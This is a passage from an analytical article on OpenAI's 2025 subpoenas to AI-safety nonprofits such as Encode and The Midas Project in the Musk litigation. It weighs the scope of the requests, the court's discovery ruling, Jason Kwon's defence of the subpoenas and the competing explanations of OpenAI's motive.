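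The other three requests would apply in full even if Encode had no connection to Musk. No. 5 covers documents "sufficient to show" all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution, which is slightly narrower than a request for every document about its funding. It is the most defensible of the three because money from Musk could pass through an intermediary, and a list of his direct gifts would miss it. But it would have required Encode to identify all its donors, including those with no link to Musk.

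Request No. 6 demanded all documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and on any possible change to them. Encode had campaigned on this subject for months. Except for legally privileged material, the request covered drafts of Encode's amicus brief, its correspondence with other critics and anything a former OpenAI employee had told it about the nonprofit board.

No. 7 covers all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". It mentions coordination with Musk only as something the documents should include, so an email from Calvin to a legislator's aide about the deadline for reporting incidents would have qualified. OpenAI's lawyers limited No. 8 to documents about Musk's involvement in the open letter, and the same wording would have worked for SB 53.

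### What OpenAI asked the others

Johnston received a similar subpoena. According to thezvi, it contains the questions about Musk and Meta and the demands for all funding sources and all documents on OpenAI's governance. It also includes a question about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. It does not mention SB 53, which makes sense if OpenAI tailored each subpoena to the recipient's work.

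The request about governance was probably more dangerous for The Midas Project than for Encode. *The OpenAI Files*, which The Midas Project published with the Tech Oversight Project, drew on confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company. The open letter had more than 10,000 signatures, and the group held private information about the signatories. Johnston wrote that OpenAI was in practice asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. The requests as thezvi describes them do not include such a list, but full compliance would have let OpenAI compile one.

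Field reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed LASST for all its documents on two California bills, SB 1047 and AB 501. AB 501, which might have blocked the conversion to a for-profit, at least concerned the restructuring, the subject of Musk's suit. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 months before Musk's bid. Musk had cautiously backed SB 1047, so OpenAI would have had some reason to ask about his contacts with its other supporters, but OpenAI reportedly wanted everything LASST had on the bill.

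Less is known about the other subpoenas. Bell said the San Francisco Foundation's had a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, then requested everything related to OpenAI's structure and governance. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, called the subpoenas to his organisation "quite broad".

### How the subpoenas arrived

Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner on a Tuesday evening when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with the papers. He later told Field that he was so surprised he gave the deputy a fist bump and wished him a good night.

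The visit was not police business, though the deputy's presence made it sound that way. Kwon wrote that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers (people who deliver legal papers), and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin does not mention a call in his published account. With or without a call, a uniformed officer at the door is an alarming way to receive a request for one's private messages, even if nobody at OpenAI chose it for that reason.

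On 19 August, while Johnston was travelling in California, his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, a local firm. Johnston eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for The Midas Project.

Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* places this in October, but Field gives the day and the minute and is more likely to be right. The headline also overstates what happened, since the visitor was a hired process server and nobody has reported a threat beyond the subpoena itself. But Johnston told an interviewer that it was "a bit scary" to learn that such a valuable company had his address.

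### Refusals and costs

Encode produced no documents. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that Encode had formally replied that it would not produce documents because Musk did not fund it. In his posts, Calvin described a written objection to providing private communications. Kwon's account is compatible with both. He wrote that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond to other requests, and he called the exchanges civil.

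Johnston found a lawyer and discussed the subpoenas with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Field writes that Johnston had so far avoided providing "the full extent" of the documents, so he may have provided some. There is no public account of what the other five organisations handed over.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that legal fees are high whether a recipient complies with a subpoena, which means searching all its records and writing detailed responses, or asks a court to quash it. He suggested that OpenAI could have offered to pay these fees. Encode, which had three full-time employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional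 life.

The Midas Project was even smaller: Johnston was its only employee, and it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. After the subpoenas, he tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. At least one insurer gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as its reason.

Insurers are reluctant to cover someone already involved in a lawsuit, so the refusals are not evidence that OpenAI set out to make Johnston uninsurable. They were still a consequence of the subpoena, and would outlast it. A watchdog without insurance has to think harder before publishing something that a large company might sue over.

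### The court's order on discovery

Critics of the subpoenas often mention that a judge rebuked OpenAI. Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised OpenAI more broadly" for its conduct in discovery. thezvi told Kwon that the judge had admonished the company for going far beyond asking whether Encode worked with OpenAI's competitors. The reported ruling supports Calvin's version better than thezvi's.

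The underlying dispute concerned Musk's bid. According to Quartz, the court had found in an order of 9 July that discovery about the bid and the letter of intent was relevant. OpenAI relied on that order when it asked the court to make Meta produce documents. By late August, Musk's lawyers were arguing that OpenAI already had his documents on the bid and that its "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". It also wanted to question Musk, his co-bidders and a representative of xAI under oath, because Musk's side had said most of their discussions were oral.

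Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported on 29 August that a federal magistrate judge had sided with Musk and blocked further discovery into the offer and any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, finding that it "must wait". The judge was presumably Thomas Hixson, whom MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) names as the magistrate judge ruling on discovery in the case that July. The words critics have in mind appear to come from the same ruling. Field quotes the judge as reconsidering the earlier permission after seeing the scope of the discovery OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening".

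That is a rebuke for overreach. But the "opening" was permission to investigate the bid, and the reported ruling postponed discovery on the bid and Meta's part in it. In Calvin's subpoena, request no. 9 and the mentions of Meta and Zuckerberg in nos. 2 and 3 concern those subjects. The demands for all funders, all documents on governance and all documents on SB 53 concern other matters. Neither Koenig nor Field reports a decision on the nonprofits' subpoenas, so the ruling is weak evidence that a court found them improper. It also doesn't show that they were proper.

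The ruling evidently did not deter OpenAI from subpoenaing nonprofits. FLI received its subpoena on 2 October, more than a month after the ruling. On 10 October, Kwon wrote that discovery was closed.

There is no report that OpenAI asked a court to enforce the subpoenas against the nonprofits. Under the federal rules, a recipient who objects in writing to a demand for documents does not have to produce them unless a court orders it. OpenAI had sought such an order against Meta after Meta objected and four rounds of talks failed. In October 2025, Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded to Encode's objection. Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, but added that discovery had ended "and that's that".

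## Kwon's defence of the subpoenas and the replies to it

Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts on X in October 2025. He wrote the first on the day Calvin published his account, and the second after Johnston asked him how any of it applied to The Midas Project. OpenAI referred Goldman to the first post when she asked for a response, so it was the company's position as well as his.

Kwon's case is stronger than many who replied to him acknowledged. Musk owns a rival AI company, had sued OpenAI repeatedly and, in Kwon's view, wanted to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode was among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon also found it strange that an AI safety group would side with Musk. A defendant in that position would want to know whether a competitor was behind the filing, and a subpoena is an ordinary way to find out.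 Kwon wrote that a subpoena assigns no fault and carries no penalty, and that a recipient with nothing relevant can say so.

Kwon did not mention an indirect link between Encode and Musk. According to Lapowsky, Encode has received money from FLI, which received money from Musk in the past. This may be why OpenAI named FLI in its requests, but it is weak evidence that Musk controls Encode. FLI has also funded the publisher of Lapowsky's article, and that does not suggest Musk was behind the article.

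### Encode's part in the lawsuit

Kwon argued that a third party who steps into active litigation is "subject to standard legal processes". Michael Page, the former litigator and OpenAI employee, answered in a post reproduced by thezvi that Encode was not a party to the case and had filed an amicus brief only on whether stopping the restructuring would be in the public interest. Page wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them.

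Page's point about parties does not refute Kwon, who had called Encode a third party. OpenAI could subpoena anyone who held relevant evidence, whether or not they had filed anything in the case. But for the same reason, the brief did little to support Kwon's argument, and it did not make Encode's emails about SB 53 any more relevant.

Page added that Delaware Attorney General Jennings had also filed an amicus brief, so he expected that "her subpoena is forthcoming". The joke is a little unfair, since nobody suspected Jennings of taking Musk's money. His argument was stronger for the recipients that had filed no brief.

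Encode's filings show why a safety group would side with Musk, which had puzzled Kwon. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only the part of Musk's request that would have stopped the restructuring, and the attached brief is mostly about safety. Encode objected that a PBC would have a weaker duty to the mission. It also doubted that a company seeking returns for investors could keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI and help it instead. The brief quoted a 2022 text message in which Altman said the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

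Leading AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, supported the filing, according to an Encode press release (2024). The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell called Kwon's reasoning "ridiculous" because most of the AI safety community was sceptical of the change to a for-profit. People who were already sceptical had a reason to oppose the change in court without being paid by Musk.

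Encode did file quickly, on 27 December 2024, one day after OpenAI published its plan. But news of a conversion had been public since the autumn and Musk's motion was already before the court, so Encode had had time to prepare.

### Encode's funding

Page wrote that if OpenAI only wanted to know who was funding Encode's effort in the case, it "had only to read the amicus brief". In the brief, Encode states that no party's lawyer wrote any of it, and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers contributed money intended to pay for it.

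The brief covered its own funding, as Page said, but it did not list Encode's donors, so Kwon was right that it left Encode's funding as a whole undisclosed. A general grant from one of Musk's associates could have freed up other money for the brief, so Encode's statement doesn't rule out every connection. Still, Encode made the statement formally to a federal court, and OpenAI had access to it for seven months before sending the subpoena.

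Page also argued that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics. He accepted that Musk was a special case, because OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to relevant evidence from others if its requests were "narrowly tailored and well-founded". He thought the requests met neither condition. All the organisations he listed had publicly criticised Musk, and the only basis OpenAI had offered for suspecting them was that they opposed the restructuring.

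thezvi, in what he calls an amateur legal analysis, cites two cases on the First Amendment's protection of political association. *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* is the closer precedent. In it, the federal appeals court that covers California protected a ballot campaign's internal messages from discovery. The protection is not absolute, but a court would probably have asked OpenAI why it needed a list of all Encode's donors when a question about Musk's direct and indirect gifts was already in the subpoena.

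### "All documents" and the lawyers' exchanges

In his second post, Kwon answered the complaint that OpenAI had demanded "all" documents about SB 53. He wrote that this was standard language, which lawyers on each side then narrow through negotiation, objections and refusals. He added that "focusing on one word ignores the other hundreds" that made the purpose clear.

Kwon is right that lawyers often begin with broad requests and expect to receive less. But the word "all" was not the main problem, since the request about the open letter also used it and was still limited to Musk's involvement.

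Kwon's explanation also depends on someone narrowing the requests, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. The lawyers' exchanges may well have been as civil as Kwon says, but Kwon describes only denials and refusals from Calvin's side. If OpenAI had offered to limit the request about SB 53, his account would have been the obvious place to mention it.

Kwon's first post makes the boilerplate explanation harder to accept. He wrote that OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who was funding Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and SB 53, but also that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". He may have meant that OpenAI suspected Musk of funding the bill's supporters and did not object to their views. Even so, his account suggests that the subpoena covered SB 53 because OpenAI wanted to know about the campaign for the bill, not because lawyers habitually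 ask for everything. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind noted that some of the messages OpenAI wanted involved its former employees, an awkward thing to request about a bill that protects whistleblowers.

Kwon also wrote that the deputy's visit "should not have been a surprise" to Calvin, who says it was. Kwon's account of a phone call before the visit relayed what OpenAI had heard through its outside law firm. The caller may not have made clear who was coming or why, but neither side has published anything that would settle the matter.

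### The Midas Project's founding date

Kwon gave a different reason for subpoenaing nonprofits that had not filed briefs. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about their funding and possible coordination.

Johnston replied that The Midas Project was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken money from him, and would have said so "if you asked a single time", as Landymore reports. He added that it had once described Musk as running xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

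Nineteen months before October 2025 was about March 2024. Musk first sued OpenAI around the beginning of that month, judging by Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). So Kwon was roughly right about the timing, and Johnston's answer does not refute that part of his claim.

However, The Midas Project was founded about half a year before the restructuring became news in the autumn of 2024, which counts against the suggestion that Musk set it up as a front to oppose the restructuring. Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's small income in its tax filing and concluded that Musk would have to be "very thrifty" if he were funding it.

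### Grimmelmann and Achiam

James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's possible funding of nonprofits was relevant to the lawsuit, especially since the links were so speculative. Page's view is more generous to OpenAI and probably better on this point, given the company's counterclaims.

Grimmelmann's other objection is harder to answer. He said Kwon's approach might be appropriate in litigation "between behemoths" such as X and OpenAI but was "really oppressive" when used on nonprofits. He compared it to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that had criticised X. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who issues a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid putting an undue burden on the recipient. Whether a burden is undue depends partly on the recipient's size, which Kwon didn't address when he argued that the subpoenas were standard practice.

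Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He was speaking for himself and took no position on SB 53. He agreed with Kwon about Musk, whom he described as "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with.

Achiam compared the episode to the 2024 dispute over the exit agreements, which he considered OpenAI's most significant crisis so far. His colleagues' quick correction of that mistake had reassured him. He concluded from it that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs". He wrote that power goes wrong through "many small choices that are all borderline but get no pushback", and he was offering some. He doesn't claim to know who approved the subpoenas,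 so his post is evidence of disagreement inside OpenAI but not of anyone's motive.

### Competing explanations of OpenAI's motive

Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". The journalist Timothy Lee doubted this, writing that he had covered similar cases for 20 years and had "never heard of a company behaving like this". According to thezvi, sending subpoenas is routine, but sending requests this broad to those who file amicus briefs is not. Nobody produced a count of how often companies subpoena them, so the claims on both sides rest on professional experience, which Lee and Page described and Kwon did not.

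OpenAI may also have sincerely suspected Musk and looked for proof on the basis of very little evidence. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom, had been making the accusation for months. In a letter described in Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links* (2025), she suggested that CANI was echoing Musk's arguments in court. CANI denied that Musk funded it and named the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig among its backers.

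O'Leary later complained that the groups would "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked about their funding, according to The Decoder. She wanted to know whether their backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, which is a fair question. But part of the evidence against CANI was that its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company belonged to an elderly couple who had named it after the street's old name. The people who followed up this clue probably did believe there was something to find.

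Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. This fits the breadth of the requests and their timing, when SB 53 was still before the legislature and the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring. It also fits past remarks by Chris Lehane, who said in a talk at Amherst College, quoted by Lapowsky, that people who attack you should have to "pay some type of price", at least through public exposure of who they are and how they benefit. But OpenAI denies that Lehane runs discovery, and no internal message has come out that connects him or anyone else to a plan to frighten the nonprofits. Johnston was unsure whether OpenAI wanted to map out its opponents or just bury him in paperwork at a critical time.

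Lee suggested that OpenAI may have had a less sinister reason: it had hired lawyers who "use scorched-earth tactics all the time" and had not supervised them closely. He wasn't sure this was any better because, he wrote, a client who hires a "bulldog lawyer" is responsible for the harm the lawyer does.

OpenAI's conduct in another case gives this some support. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing the company over ChatGPT's part in his death. Lapowsky reports that OpenAI asked for guest lists and eulogies from his memorial service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, thinks the aim was to make the litigation "hell" for them, so the example can also support the theory of intimidation. Whatever the motive, the Raines have no hidden link to Musk, which suggests that OpenAI's lawyers make very broad demands even when no rival is involved.

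Kwon's posts are the main problem for Lee's explanation. thezvi wrote that he would have been willing to let the matter go if Kwon had blamed an overzealous lawyer and apologised. Kwon instead published the requests and defended them. This rules out that he disapproved of them once he had read them, but he may not have read them closely until after Calvin complained.

The explanations are compatible, and a mixture of two fits the evidence best. OpenAI's leaders seem to have really suspected Musk, and its lawyers turned that suspicion into demands far wider than it justified. Deliberate intimidation remains possible and would explain the requests about SB 53 and governance particularly well. But so would a wish to learn the opponents' strategy, which Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought was OpenAI's aim.

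A few people thought the critics were exaggerating. When Lee called the subpoenas "scorched-earth legal tactics", Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that this was "extremely hyperbolic". He has a point about the phrase, since OpenAI apparently took none of the nonprofits to court for refusing. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thought OpenAI had overreached but thanked it for "using courts like a civilized institution". He preferred this to AI companies investigating each other with AI-assisted intimidation, because court proceedings expose the companies to criticism from human lawyers. Courts do offer that protection, but a lawyer can issue a subpoena without a judge seeing it first, so the recipient gets little protection without paying for a lawyer or finding one who works for free.

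### OpenAI's position since October 2025

Neither Kwon nor OpenAI has publicly apologised for the subpoenas or produced evidence that Musk funded any of the seven nonprofits. In 2026, the company was still referring Lapowsky to Kwon's first post. By then, O'Leary had joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy.

Kwon made further accusations against Musk in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware on 6 April 2026, weeks before the trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that he asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior". Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* reports that Kwon accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI. Kwon cited a New Yorker article published that day, which reported that Musk had hired investigators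 to gather damaging material on Altman. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter.

If the New Yorker's report is right, OpenAI had good reason to think that Musk was secretly working against it. But hiring investigators does not show that he funded nonprofits, and Russell's account of the letter does not mention Encode, The Midas Project or any other subpoena recipient. As of November 2026, OpenAI's web page setting out its case against Musk accused him of a smear campaign run through "intermediaries" and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it did not mention the subpoena recipients or claim that he had paid any of the nonprofits.
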